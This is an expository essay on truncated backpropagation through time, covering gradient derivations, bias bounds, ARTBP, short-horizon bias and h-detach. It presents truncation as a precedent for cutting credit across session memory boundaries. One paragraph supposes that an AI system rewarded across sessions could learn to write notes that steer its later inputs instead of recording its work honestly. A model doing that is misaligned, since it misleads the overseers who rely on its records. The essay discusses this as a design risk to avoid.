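# Truncated backpropagation through time as a precedent for cutting credit across memory boundaries

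## Recurrent networks, hidden state and the truncated gradient

Truncated backpropagation through time is a method for training recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. It limits how many earlier steps a training update takes into account. The method was common by 1990 because the exact calculation is impractical on long sequences, and researchers still use it. In its usual form, the internal state still carries information forward past the limit, but the training signal, which runs backward, stops there.

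### States, losses and credit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written together as $\theta$. Suppose a network predicts the next character of a text. After each prediction, a formula compares the output with the actual character and gives a single number, the loss, which is small for a good prediction and large for a bad one. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For each parameter, it gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

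A recurrent network takes one input per step. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector of numbers left over from the step before, and produces a new hidden state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, \theta)$$

The function $f$ and the parameters $\theta$ are the same at every step. The output and the loss $\ell_t$ at step $t$ both depend on $h_t$, and the total loss $L$ is the sum of the $\ell_t$. The hidden state has a fixed size and is the only link between steps, so a fact from step 3 can affect step 300 only if 297 successive updates preserve some trace of it.

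Suppose the narrator's name appears in the first line of a story and is needed again two pages later. A computation near the start has to put the name into the hidden state (a write), and a later computation has to use it (a read). Only the later loss shows whether the write was useful. Credit is the part of a training update that depends on how an earlier computation affected a later loss. Without it, training does not favour storing the name for use two pages later.

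### The exact gradient

Backpropagation through time (BPTT) computes the exact gradient of a recurrent network. It treats the network as a very deep ordinary network with one layer per time step and the same parameters in every layer. The usual reference is a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues, but the online text *Backpropagation through time* notes that Werbos had already described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

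A change in $\theta$ alters $h_t$ along two routes. It alters the update at step $t$ directly, and it alters $h_{t-1}$, which then feeds into $h_t$. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, give each route a symbol. $J_t$ is the direct effect: the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $\theta$ for a fixed $h_{t-1}$. $B_t$ is the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, that is, how far a small change in one state shifts the next. Together they give

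$$\frac{dh_t}{d\theta} = J_t + B_t\,\frac{dh_{t-1}}{d\theta}$$

The same equation holds one step earlier, and one step before that. Substituting it into itself until the first step (and assuming that the initial state $h_0$ does not depend on $\theta$) turns the recursion into a sum:

$$\frac{dh_t}{d\theta} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(B_t B_{t-1} \cdots B_{j+1}\right) J_j$$

For $j = t$ the product is empty and counts as 1. Now write $g_t$ for the derivative of the loss $\ell_t$ with respect to $h_t$. The gradient of the total loss is

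$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t} \sum_{j \le t} g_t \left(B_t B_{t-1} \cdots B_{j+1}\right) J_j$$

Each term, read from right to left, follows one chain of influence. The parameters affect the state at step $j$, the state-to-state derivatives carry that effect forward to the state at step $t$, and that state affects the loss at step $t$. The terms with $j < t$ assign credit for later losses to earlier computations.

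Nobody sums these terms one by one. The algorithm runs the network forward, stores what it computed, and then works backwards from the last step, where $\delta_t$ is simply $g_t$. In the form used by Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, the backward pass is the recursion

$$\delta_t = g_t + \delta_{t+1} B_{t+1}$$

where $\delta_t$ collects the effect of the state $h_t$ on every loss from step $t$ onwards. Adding up $\delta_t J_t$ over all steps gives the same gradient as the double sum.

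### Four steps, two windows

The gradient for a four-step sequence has ten terms. Suppose training splits the sequence into two windows, steps 1–2 and steps 3–4, and lets gradients flow only within each window.

| Loss | Terms that survive | Terms that the cut removes |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $g_1 J_1$ | none |
| $\ell_2$ | $g_2 J_2$ and $g_2 B_2 J_1$ | none |
| $\ell_3$ | $g_3 J_3$ | $g_3 B_3 J_2$ and $g_3 B_3 B_2 J_1$ |
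| $\ell_4$ | $g_4 J_4$ and $g_4 B_4 J_3$ | $g_4 B_4 B_3 J_2$ and $g_4 B_4 B_3 B_2 J_1$ |

Truncation removes four of the ten terms, exactly the ones that contain $B_3$, the derivative of the first state in the second window with respect to the last state in the first window. Cutting the sequence is therefore equivalent to setting $B_3$ to zero during the backward pass, so $\delta_2$ becomes $g_2$ instead of $g_2 + \delta_3 B_3$. Tallec and Ollivier define truncated BPTT this way, as dropping the second term of the backward recursion at the end of every window.

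The surviving terms of the second window still depend on the first window, because the network computed $h_3$ from $h_2$, and a different $h_2$ would have given different values of $g_3$ and $J_3$. Truncation treats $h_2$ as a constant, so its derivative is zero.

As a procedure the method is short. Here $k$ is the length of a window and $\eta$ the size of a training step:

```
h ← initial state
for each window of k steps, in order:
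    loss ← 0
    for each step t in the window:
        h ← f(h, x_t, θ)
        loss ← loss + ℓ_t(h)
    θ ← θ − η · gradient(loss, θ)
    h ← stop_gradient(h)
```

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged and passes no gradient back. Magenta's *Waybackprop* (2017), a post from a Google research project on music, explains that the operator marks a value as constant during differentiation, so the backward pass stops there. The sample code in Lightning AI's *Truncated Backpropagation Through Time (TBPTT)* splits sequences of 100 steps into ten windows of ten and updates the parameters after each window. It then detaches the hidden state before the next window begins, so no gradient flows back into earlier windows.

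The truncated and exact methods differ so little that software can offer both. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) describes code for a current family of recurrent networks. The code accepts a starting state for each segment of a sequence and returns a final one. If the user leaves the returned state in the computation graph (the record of operations through which gradients flow), the backward pass runs through all segments, while detaching it gives truncated BPTT. Both methods produce the same outputs for given parameters.

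### Chunked or sliding, carried or reset

The procedure above is the chunked form, in which windows lie end to end. Credit from a loss can go back only to the start of that loss's window, so the distance depends on where in the window the loss occurs. In a window of 100 steps, credit from the last loss reaches 99 earlier steps, while credit from the first reaches no earlier steps.

Williams and Peng (1990), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Algorithm for On-Line Training of Recurrent Network Trajectories*, also describe a sliding form, which runs a fresh backward pass over the most recent $k$ steps each time the network takes a new step. Brownlee (2017) quotes their definition at length in *A Gentle Introduction to Backpropagation Through Time*. Williams and Peng generalise this form by letting the network take $m$ new steps between backward passes. With $m = 1$ the window slides one step at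 a time, with $m = k$ the windows lie end to end, and values in between make them overlap. In their abstract, they describe truncation as already widely used, not as their own invention. Sutskever (2013), in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, dates its earliest use to work by Elman in 1990.

In the four-step example, a sliding window of two steps restores the term $g_3 B_3 J_2$, because step 2 is within reach of the loss at step 3, and so keeps seven of the ten terms. More generally, if the algorithm counts each loss once, every loss reaches back at least $k - m$ steps (or to the start of the sequence). The sliding form takes more computation because it works backwards through $k$ steps for every new step, while the chunked form works through one. Under a sliding window of two or more steps, any two neighbouring steps share some window, so credit can cross every point in the sequence.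 The chunked form has fixed boundaries that no credit crosses, and it resembles training an AI system one session at a time more than the sliding form does.

The hidden state at the start of a window is a separate choice. Carried state means the new window starts from the previous window's final state. Reset state means it starts from a default value, often a vector of zeros. Sutskever illustrates the difference with a 1,000-step sequence. One can cut it into 50 pieces of 20 steps and treat each piece as an unrelated training example. This often works, but the network cannot capture any dependency longer than 20 steps. Truncated BPTT with carried state takes the same amount of computation per update, and its hidden states have passed through many more steps, so they may hold useful information about the distant past.

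The name "truncated BPTT" alone does not specify whether an experiment carried the hidden state from one window to the next or reset it. Tallec and Ollivier note that the state usually carries over. But Tang and Glass (2018), in *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition*, found that later practice in that field treated windows as separate chains starting from zero, and only sometimes kept the hidden vectors from one to the next. Elsayed and colleagues report that resets at segment boundaries are also usual for modern linear recurrent models. Lightning AI's code combines the two approaches, carrying the state through the ten windows of one sequence and resetting it for the next batch.

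Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, distinguish two effects of a window's edge. Missing information about the past disturbs the state in the forward pass, and cutting the backward recursion omits the gradient contributions of later losses. Resetting the state at the edge produces both effects. Carrying the state forward removes most of the first effect, though some remains because the network computed that state with parameters that training has since updated. The contributions of later losses are still missing. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) carries state in this way and reports that the model still learns to model a sequence given earlier context, even though gradients stop between chunks.

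### Why practitioners truncate

Memory is the most pressing reason to truncate. The backward pass needs the values from the forward pass in reverse order, and storing them all takes memory proportional to the length of the sequence. According to Magenta, recomputing each value when it is needed takes hardly any memory, but the time grows with the square of the length; storing some values and recomputing the rest falls in between. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* explains that processing a long sequence in segments bounds memory only if the state is detached. Otherwise gradients run through all the segments, and every segment's saved values have to stay in memory. According to the post, windows typically ran from 50 to 1,000 steps.

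Exact gradients also require a lot of computation per update. Sutskever compares the computation for an exact gradient over 1,000 steps to that of a forward and a backward pass through a 1,000-layer network, and it yields only one parameter update. Windows of 20 steps yield 50 updates over the same data. Tallec and Ollivier count the slower learning that results from fewer updates among the main drawbacks of the exact method.

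Williams and Peng designed their algorithm for networks that run continually and never return to an initial state, so there is no convenient end from which to work backwards. Truncation suits this case because the gradient from the first window doesn't depend on anything after it, so training can update the network before the second window exists. A developer who trains a system on today's session before tomorrow's has taken place is in the same position.

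Long products of derivatives also cause numerical trouble. A term that links step 1 to step 1,000 contains 999 factors of the form $B_t$, and such a product tends either to shrink towards zero or to grow without limit. Truncation shortens these products. *Backpropagation Through Time*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats the resulting emphasis on short-term influence as an advantage because it favours simpler and more stable models. That is a judgement about typical tasks, and it offers little help when the long-range effect is the one that matters. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) describes the trade-off more neutrally: truncation saves memory but makes the gradient less accurate and systematically biased.

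### The causal path and the credit path

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what the cut does. Let the state be a single number with the update

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + u\,x_t$$

Here $u$ controls how strongly an input enters the state, and $w$ controls how much of the old state persists. The state starts at zero. The input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, and the only loss comes at step 4. Running the network forward gives $h_1 = u$, $h_2 = wu$, $h_3 = w^2u$ and $h_4 = w^3u$, so the final state is proportional to $u$.

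The exact derivative of $h_4$ with respect to $u$ is $w^3$. If we cut the sequence after step 2 and carry the state across, the second window receives $h_2$ as a constant and computes $h_4 = w^2 h_2$. This expression does not contain $u$, so the truncated derivative is zero. The first window has no loss of its own, so training will never adjust $u$, however much the result depends on it. The derivative with respect to $w$ is only partly lost, because the second window uses $w$ twice. The truncated derivative is $2w^2u$ and the exact one is $3w^2u$. The missing third comes from the state update before the cut.

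A causal path is a route by which an earlier computation changes a later input or result, and a credit path is one by which a later loss changes the training of an earlier computation. Exact BPTT keeps both across the whole sequence, while resetting the hidden state removes both at the edge of the window. Carrying the state across that edge with a stop-gradient keeps the causal path but cuts the credit path.

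*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a language model with a persistent internal state. The decoder context determines which earlier text the model can use for a prediction, while the gradient window determines how far credit can propagate through the state. A designer can set the two separately. However, the paper does not test learning across truncated gradient windows, so it does not show how this separation affects what the model learns.

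Truncation also affects writing and reading unequally. Elsayed and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the state from the previous step is always treated as a constant. Feedback can then train how the network uses its current state, but it cannot correct the earlier update that produced that state. They warn that truncation can make learning myopic, but add that the network may still learn longer dependencies indirectly, because the state can preserve earlier observations. In ordinary recurrent networks, the same parameters do the writing and the reading, so an update from the second window also changes how the network writes in future, though not in response to whether the earlier write helped.

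The distinction matters for AI systems that write notes in one session and read them in a later one. Developers want usable notes, since a system that starts from nothing each time repeats its work. They may be much less willing to train the system to steer its own later inputs, which could happen if rewards from later sessions reinforced whatever note had led to them, whether or not it was an honest record of the work. Truncated BPTT with carried state is a well-studied case of passing information forward across a boundary without passing the gradient back across it.

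## The size and direction of the truncation bias

Truncation bias is the difference between the expected truncated gradient and the true gradient. Its harm depends on the size and direction of the terms that truncation drops. If they are small, or push the parameters the same way as the remaining terms, training still lowers the loss, though perhaps more slowly. If they are larger than the remaining terms and push the opposite way, the updates make the model worse.

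### An example with one parameter

Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ and one fixed number $a$. Its prediction is $\theta + a s$, where $s$ is the carried state. The previous window produced that state by the simplest possible rule, $s = \theta$. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + a s - 1)^2$$

The full gradient includes the effect of $\theta$ through $s$ as well as its direct effect, and the truncated gradient includes only the direct one:

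$$\text{full} = (1+a)\big((1+a)\theta - 1\big), \qquad \text{truncated} = (1+a)\theta - 1$$

At $\theta = 0$ these come to $-(1+a)$ and $-1$.

| $a$ | Full gradient | Truncated gradient | Error as a multiple of the full gradient | Truncated training with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.33 | converges |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 | 3 | converges |
| −2 | +1 | −1 | 2 | diverges |

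With $a = 0.5$, the truncated gradient has the right sign but is too small. With $a = -0.75$, it is four times too large because it omits an effect that would cancel most of the direct one, but training still reaches the right answer.

With $a = -2$ the prediction is $-\theta$, so the best value of $\theta$ is $-1$. Training moves against the gradient. The full gradient of $+1$ therefore lowers $\theta$ towards $-1$, and the truncated gradient of $-1$ raises it. Each truncated update multiplies the distance from $-1$ by $1 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate only makes the divergence slower. (If $s$ lags one update behind $\theta$, the factor changes but still exceeds 1.)

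### A bound for influences that fade

In a real network the omitted terms can run back through thousands of steps, and computing them would defeat the purpose of truncating. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, bound their size instead, on the assumption that influence fades with distance. Write $\phi_k$ for the length of the derivative of a loss with respect to the hidden state $k$ steps earlier, with the loss taken at a random point in the sequence. They assume that there is some lag $\tau$ and some factor $\beta$ below 1 such that

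$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_{k+1}] \le \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\phi_k] \quad \text{for all } k \ge \tau$$

The influence may grow or shrink in any way up to lag $\tau$, but with each further step its average falls to at most $\beta$ times its previous value. A further assumption is that the direct effect of the parameters on any one state, the $J_t$ of the double sum above, never exceeds some number $M$.

Suppose every loss reaches back $K$ steps. Truncation then drops the terms for all lags beyond $K$. Each dropped term is at most $M\phi_k$, and beyond $\tau$ the average $\phi_k$ shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series, which has a finite sum. So for $K \ge \tau$

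$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_K] - g\big\| \;\le\; M\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_\tau]\,\frac{\beta^{K-\tau}}{1-\beta}$$

where $\hat g_K$ is the truncated gradient and $g$ the true one. If $K$ is smaller than $\tau$, the bound also has to include every influence between lags $K$ and $\tau$, and these need not decay at all.

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\tau = 10$, a window of 20 steps gives a bound on the bias of $0.9^{10}/0.1$, or about 3.49, in units of $M\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_\tau]$, which is roughly the most that a single step at lag 10 contributes on average. A window of 50 gives $0.9^{40}/0.1$, or about 0.148. Every 22 extra steps divide the bound by ten. The bound is very sensitive to the decay rate, though. With $\beta = 0.99$, it is about 67 for a window of 50, and dividing it by ten takes 229 more steps.

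The bound assumes that every loss is backpropagated through $K$ steps, as it is with a sliding window. Aicher and colleagues point out that the chunked form, a common default, gives too much weight to short lags. In their experiments, they backpropagate through $2K$ steps for every $K$ losses, so each loss reaches back at least $K$ steps.

The effect of the bias on training depends on its size relative to the true gradient, a ratio written here as $\delta$. If $\delta$ is below 1, the bias is shorter than the true gradient, so the expected update still points within 90 degrees of the right direction. Aicher and colleagues prove that training then still converges, in the sense that the true gradient becomes small at some point during training, provided that the loss is smooth enough, the noise in the gradients is limited and the steps are small. Their bound is $1/(1-\delta)$ times as large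 as the one for unbiased gradients, so a relative bias of 0.5 doubles it and a relative bias of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of updates, offsetting these increases takes 4 and 100 times as many updates, respectively. These are worst-case figures, and training can converge even when $\delta$ is above 1, as it does in the one-parameter example with $a = -0.75$, where $\delta$ is 3.

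The true gradient is unknown during training, which makes $\delta$ hard to check, so Schiller and Müller derive a guarantee that uses the truncated gradient instead. If a bound $\epsilon$ on the error is smaller than the length of the truncated gradient, the angle between the two gradients is at most the arcsine of the ratio of $\epsilon$ to that length. For instance, an error bound of half the length limits the angle to 30 degrees. Once the truncated gradient shrinks below $\epsilon$ as training proceeds, the bound no longer guarantees anything about direction and only limits how large the true gradient can be.

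### When influence does not fade

The assumption of decay fails when derivatives grow with distance, and then no window shorter than the whole sequence bounds the bias. But the assumption can hold even if some steps don't shrink the influence. Aicher and colleagues give an example of a network that amplifies its state at each step but resets it to zero whenever certain inputs occur. If those inputs are frequent enough, influence still fades on average.

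The assumption is also hard to check. In networks with a large hidden state, trained without the usual methods for keeping parameters small, Aicher and colleagues often estimated a decay factor close to 1 or above it, and their method then required impractically long windows. This happened because a few components of the state decayed slowly, though most decayed quickly. Aicher and colleagues suspect that the slow components may have little effect on the parameters, in which case a better measure of length would ignore them, but the paper leaves this for later work.

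The bound is also in tension with the purpose of memory, because it is most reassuring about networks that make little use of the distant past. If a network preserves the narrator's name for 300 steps, the influence along that route does not decay during those steps. Aicher and colleagues note that a network whose gradients fade too fast cannot learn long-term dependencies.

The decay rate also depends on the current parameters, so it changes as the network learns. Aicher and colleagues tested this by training an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps, on a copying task. The network had to read ten random symbols and then repeat them in order. Early in training the influence vanished quickly, and short windows had little bias. As the network learned to hold on to the symbols, the window needed for a given relative bias grew and then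 levelled off. Someone who measured the decay only at the start of training would have chosen too short a window.

For this task, in which the model has to remember each symbol for ten steps, they report perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and rises with the model's uncertainty. Perplexity ended at 1.65 with $K = 5$, but between 1.036 and 1.043 with all settings from 10 to 30. An adaptive method, which re-estimates the bias during training and adjusts the window, did slightly better, at 1.02 to 1.03.

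On ordinary text, the results were less consistent. Next-word perplexity on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 136.5 at $K = 10$ to 124.0 at $K = 300$. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it rose from 99.9 to 161.2 over the same range. Longer windows mean fewer updates per pass over the data, so these comparisons mix the effects of the bias and of slower training.

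Schiller and Müller avoided that confusion by holding the parameters fixed while they measured the bias. They trained small recurrent networks with 16 state variables to simulate a nonlinear dynamical system, then compared truncated with full gradients in five trained networks on 20 stretches of the data. With no extra context around the stretch, the median error was 1.33. With 40 extra steps on each side, it was 0.012, about 110 times smaller. Extra steps before the stretch helped consistently. Extra steps after it, which bring in later losses, helped mainly once there were enough steps before it, because each stretch started from a reset state and an inaccurate state also disturbs the backward pass. They note that this part of the error vanishes if the starting state is exact.

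A more accurate gradient did not always produce a better network. Schiller and Müller trained new networks for 5,000 updates each. With no extra context, the test error was 1.58 times that of full BPTT. It was 1.51 times with 10 steps of context on each side, 2.25 times with 20, and 1.12 times with 40. They attribute the poor result at 20 to short, noisy training on a problem with many local solutions. With five runs per setting, these results are weak evidence of how much bias a network can tolerate.

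### Late influences with the opposite sign

The decay bound limits the size of the omitted terms but not their direction. Tallec and Ollivier built a task, influence balancing, in which the truncated gradient points in the wrong direction. They illustrate it with training to find the right daily dose of a drug whose effects arrive after different delays.

The task has a row of 23 agents, each with a numerical state. At every step, each agent keeps half of its state and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's state. The ten agents on the left also receive $+\theta$, and the thirteen on the right receive $-\theta$. The goal is to bring the leftmost agent's state to 1 by adjusting $\theta$. Increasing $\theta$ raises that state at first, because the nearby agents receive $+\theta$. The negative influences take longer to reach the leftmost agent, but there are more of them.

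Tallec and Ollivier used chunked windows with carried state. Training diverged with windows of 10 and 100 steps and converged with 200. The update equations show why 100 steps were too few. A signal can cross the whole row in 23 steps, but half of each state stays put at every step, so a signal from the far end takes about 46 steps on average. Losses early in a window also reach back only a few steps, so their gradients include only the positive influences. For a settled row, the table gives the effect of $\theta$ on the leftmost agent that a truncated gradient includes, on average.

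| Window | Average effect counted | Outcome in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | +5.5 | diverged |
| 100 steps | +0.6 | diverged |
| 200 steps | −2.7 | converged |
| No cut | −6.0 | (true effect) |

The sign changes at a window of about 110 steps. A sliding window of 100 steps would have given the right sign, because every loss would have reached back far enough to include almost all of the negative influences. In the chunked form, a window several times longer than the delay can still give a gradient that points the wrong way. Tallec and Ollivier note that reducing the learning rate does not help, as in the one-parameter example.

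The task was designed to make truncation fail, so it shows that failure can happen, but not how often. Its structure is ordinary, though. Anything with an early benefit and a larger delayed harm has it, including a shortcut that saves effort in the current window and causes problems in a later one.

### Random cuts with compensation

Tallec and Ollivier also propose a way to remove the bias while keeping most windows short. Their method, Anticipated Reweighted Truncated Backpropagation (ARTBP), places the cuts at random. Random placement alone is insufficient, because credit that has to travel far is still more likely to meet a cut than credit that travels a short way. ARTBP therefore enlarges the credit that gets through. At step $t$ the backward pass is cut with probability $c_t$. In the notation used earlier, the recursion becomes

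$$\tilde\delta_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{if there is a cut after step } t \\[4pt] g_t + \dfrac{1}{1-c_t}\,\tilde\delta_{t+1}B_{t+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof works backwards from the last step, where $\tilde\delta$ is exact. Suppose $\tilde\delta_{t+1}$ is correct on average. With probability $c_t$ it contributes nothing to step $t$, and with probability $1-c_t$ it contributes $1/(1-c_t)$ times its normal amount. The average contribution is the normal amount, so $\tilde\delta_t$ is also correct on average, and so on back to the first step. The proof holds only if the cuts do not change the forward pass, which is the case when the state is carried across every cut.

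The compensation adds noise to the gradient estimate. If the probability of a cut is 1 in 50 at every step, credit crosses 50 steps about 36 per cent of the time, and the compensation multiplies it by 2.7. Credit crosses 500 steps about once in 24,000 attempts, and is then multiplied by 24,000. Tallec and Ollivier reduce this problem by making a cut less likely the longer the current window has run. The multiplier then grows as a power of the window's length instead of exponentially, but the method occasionally has to store a very long window.

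ARTBP converged in all five runs on influence balancing with windows that averaged about 16 steps, where fixed windows of 100 had failed. The gain on real text was small. Tallec and Ollivier trained LSTMs to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, using either fixed windows of 50 steps or random ones averaging 50. The test error was 1.43 bits per character for ordinary truncation and 1.40 for ARTBP, but ordinary truncation did slightly better on the training data. They cite results of 1.26 to 1.38 for similar models, so other details of the training mattered more than the bias. Plausibly, next-character prediction depends mostly on recent text, and the omitted long-range terms were too small or too inconsistent in sign to have much effect on training.

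ARTBP cannot correct the bias at a boundary where credit is always cut. The proof requires every $c_t$ to be below 1, because enlarging a term can make up for the times it is missing only if it sometimes appears. A developer who always stops credit at the end of a session has $c_t = 1$ there, and has to either accept the bias or let some credit through.

### Short horizons and cautious learning rates

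A consistent bias also appears when the carried state is another network's weights. In meta-optimization, an outer training process adjusts the settings of an inner one, such as its learning rate. The inner network's weights carry over from one update to the next, as a hidden state does between time steps. A full inner run may take many thousands of updates, so the outer process usually optimizes over only the next hundred or so.

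Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that truncating the horizon makes the outer process set learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even with a horizon of 100 steps. They tested one version that fits a whole schedule by rerunning the inner training from scratch, and another that adapts the learning rate during a single run. Both did much worse than a fixed learning rate chosen by hand, and in some runs the inner training nearly stalled.

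They explain the effect with a loss shaped like a valley, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, where each gradient contains random noise. The noise makes the weights jitter across the steep directions, which adds to the loss. Cutting the learning rate reduces the jitter at once, so the loss falls within a few steps. The cut also slows progress along the flat directions, but the harm from this appears much later. If the curvature along a flat direction is 0.01, a learning rate of 1 closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance per step, while 0.1 closes 0.1 per cent. A short horizon therefore includes nearly all of the benefit of a cut and almost none of the harm.

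Both ingredients are necessary. Wu and colleagues show that for a quadratic loss without noise, choosing the learning rate and momentum that minimise the next loss is also the best long-run policy. Without momentum, the same holds for the learning rate when the loss is noisy but its curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Whether a short horizon does harm therefore depends on the problem. It does when an action has a quick effect on one part of the problem and a slow, opposing effect on another, and they argue that most neural network training is of this kind.

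Unlike truncation in BPTT as described so far, a short horizon changes the objective itself, since the outer process is judged on the loss at the end of the horizon. In the version that adapts during a single run, however, the weights carry over from one horizon to the next but credit from later losses does not flow back, as with carried state and a stop-gradient. Wu and colleagues expect any short-horizon objective to fail over much longer runs unless it corrects for the bias.

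### Longer windows or larger networks

Lengthening the window to remove bias takes computation that could be used elsewhere. Javed, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks*, measured this trade-off on trace patterning, a prediction task modelled on animal conditioning. The network receives one of 20 patterns, and for ten of them a signal follows 24 to 36 steps later. At each step the network must predict the discounted sum of future signals while ignoring five irrelevant inputs. Each method could use about 4,000 arithmetic operations per step for a larger network or a longer window.

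The best combination was a window of 15 steps with four hidden features. Windows of 3 steps with ten features and 5 steps with eight features did worst, while 20 steps with three features and 30 steps with two fell in between. When Javed and colleagues fixed the size at ten features and let the computation grow, performance improved as the window lengthened from 1 to 15 steps. That comparison isolates the effect of the window and shows that truncation caused the poor results of short windows. On a second benchmark, predicting future scores in Atari video games, the best setting within the computation limit was a window of 5 steps with seven features, so the right balance depends on the task.

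The truncation window that performed best in trace patterning is shorter than the shortest delay between pattern and signal, so no credit could pass directly from the signal's arrival back to the step at which the pattern appeared. The network still learned to predict the signal. This is partly because the pattern is already informative when it appears, since the target at that moment includes the discounted future signal. Javed and colleagues' own networks did better than any truncated one within the compute budget. These networks restrict their connections so that real-time recurrent learning, which computes the exact gradient forwards in time, takes little compute.

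Looped transformers provide a much larger comparison. These language models pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times before predicting each token (a word or part of a word). The recurrence runs over depth instead of time, and both *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) and the scaling work that follows truncate it by sending gradients back through only the last few loops. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* derives a bound of the same form as the one for time. If each loop multiplies small changes in the state by at most a factor $\sigma < 1$, the gradient error is at most proportional to $\sigma^k$, where $k$ is the number of loops that receive gradients.

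Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, trained nearly 600 such models, separately varying how many loops ran forward and how many received gradients. They measured each model by the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss. According to their fitted formula, the repeated block performs like one with about 2.8 times its actual parameters when all eight loops receive gradients, and about 2.2 times when only the last two do. Truncating to two loops therefore loses roughly a third of the gain from looping.

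With the number of loops fixed at eight, training only the last two reaches the same loss as training all eight with about a third less computation, because the computation saved can go toward a larger model and more data. If the number of loops can change, it is better to run fewer loops and train all of them. With equal computation, four fully trained loops gave a lower loss than eight loops with two trained at all five model sizes, by 0.028 nats per token (the unit of the loss) for the smallest model and 0.009 for the largest.

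Xiong and colleagues thus find that truncation does moderate harm under conditions that favor it. All loops serve the same prediction, and the early loops use the same weights as the late ones, so training the late loops also trains the early ones. Across a memory boundary between sessions, the earlier computation may serve a different purpose from the later one. A developer also cannot simply choose to have fewer sessions, as they can with loops.

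### Gradients blocked on purpose

A network sometimes learns long-range dependencies better from a biased gradient than from the exact one. An LSTM passes two states from step to step. The cell state changes mainly by gated additions, which let gradients travel a long way with little distortion. The other state, usually written $h$, feeds into the gates through weight matrices. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) shows that when those weights are large, the gradient terms that pass through $h$ can grow large enough to outweigh the cell-state terms, which carry the information about distant events.

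Their remedy applies a stop-gradient to $h$ at each step with some fixed probability, and never to the cell state. Unlike ARTBP, the method does not compensate for the credit it removes, so the gradient is biased by design. On average, this bias shrinks every gradient term that passes through $h$, and terms that pass through $h$ more often shrink more.

On a copying task in which the network has to hold its input for 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82 per cent accuracy in its best run and much less in others. With h-detach, accuracy reached 100 per cent and depended less on the random starting point. Kanuparthi and colleagues also trained networks with a delay of 100 steps and tested them on longer delays. At 200 steps, accuracy was 65 per cent with ordinary training and 91 per cent with h-detach at a blocking probability of 0.25. At 1,000 steps, the figures were 29 and 63 per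 cent. On a less artificial task, classifying images of handwritten digits from their pixels in scrambled order, accuracy rose only from 91.1 to 92.3 per cent.

The size of a bias is a poor guide to its effect unless we also know which gradient terms are missing. h-detach discards large terms that interfere with long-range learning, but still lets credit pass through the cell state along the whole sequence. A stop-gradient on the full state at the end of a window also blocks credit through the cell state, so it removes the terms that h-detach preserves across that boundary.

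## Where training settles when the gradient is cut

Under standard conditions, stochastic gradient descent is guaranteed to approach a point where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss, provided the gradient estimates are right on average. Tallec and Ollivier point out that truncation removes this guarantee. Training with a cut gradient can diverge if the gradient has the wrong sign, but otherwise it usually settles somewhere. There, the loss in each window is as low as training can make it given the state that window receives, but training has not adjusted the state passed on to reduce the loss in later windows.

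### One write and one read

Two windows with one parameter each are enough to show this. Window 1 writes a number $w$ into the carried state and has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, so its own task favours writing 1. Window 2 multiplies the number it receives by $r$ and should produce 3, so its loss is $\tfrac12(rw-3)^2$. The gradient of the total loss has two components:

$$\text{for } w:\;\; (w-1) + r(rw-3), \qquad \text{for } r:\;\; w(rw-3)$$

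A stop-gradient between the windows removes the term $r(rw-3)$, which is all the credit that the write receives for window 2's loss.

If $r$ stays at 1, training with the gradient cut settles at $w=1$, where window 1 has no loss and window 2 has a loss of 2. Training with full credit settles at the compromise $w=2$, where each window has a loss of one half, for a total of 1.

If training also adjusts $r$, cutting the gradient still gives $w=1$, but $r$ rises to 3 and the total loss falls to zero. Training with full credit reaches the same point. With the cut, the read adapts to a value written only to reduce the first window's loss, and it could have adapted to any nonzero write.

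If window 1's target is 0 instead of 1, cut training drives $w$ to 0. Window 2 then produces 0 whatever $r$ is, and its loss stays at 4.5. Learning to read also stops early, because the update for $r$ contains the factor $w$. Starting from $w=r=1$, with small steps of equal size for both parameters, $r$ never passes 4. Training with full credit would keep $w$ small but nonzero and make $r$ large enough to compensate. For example, $w=0.1$ and $r=30$ give a total loss of 0.005, and a smaller $w$ with a larger $r$ brings it as close to zero as we like. Even if $r$ could not exceed 3, the best total would be 0.45.

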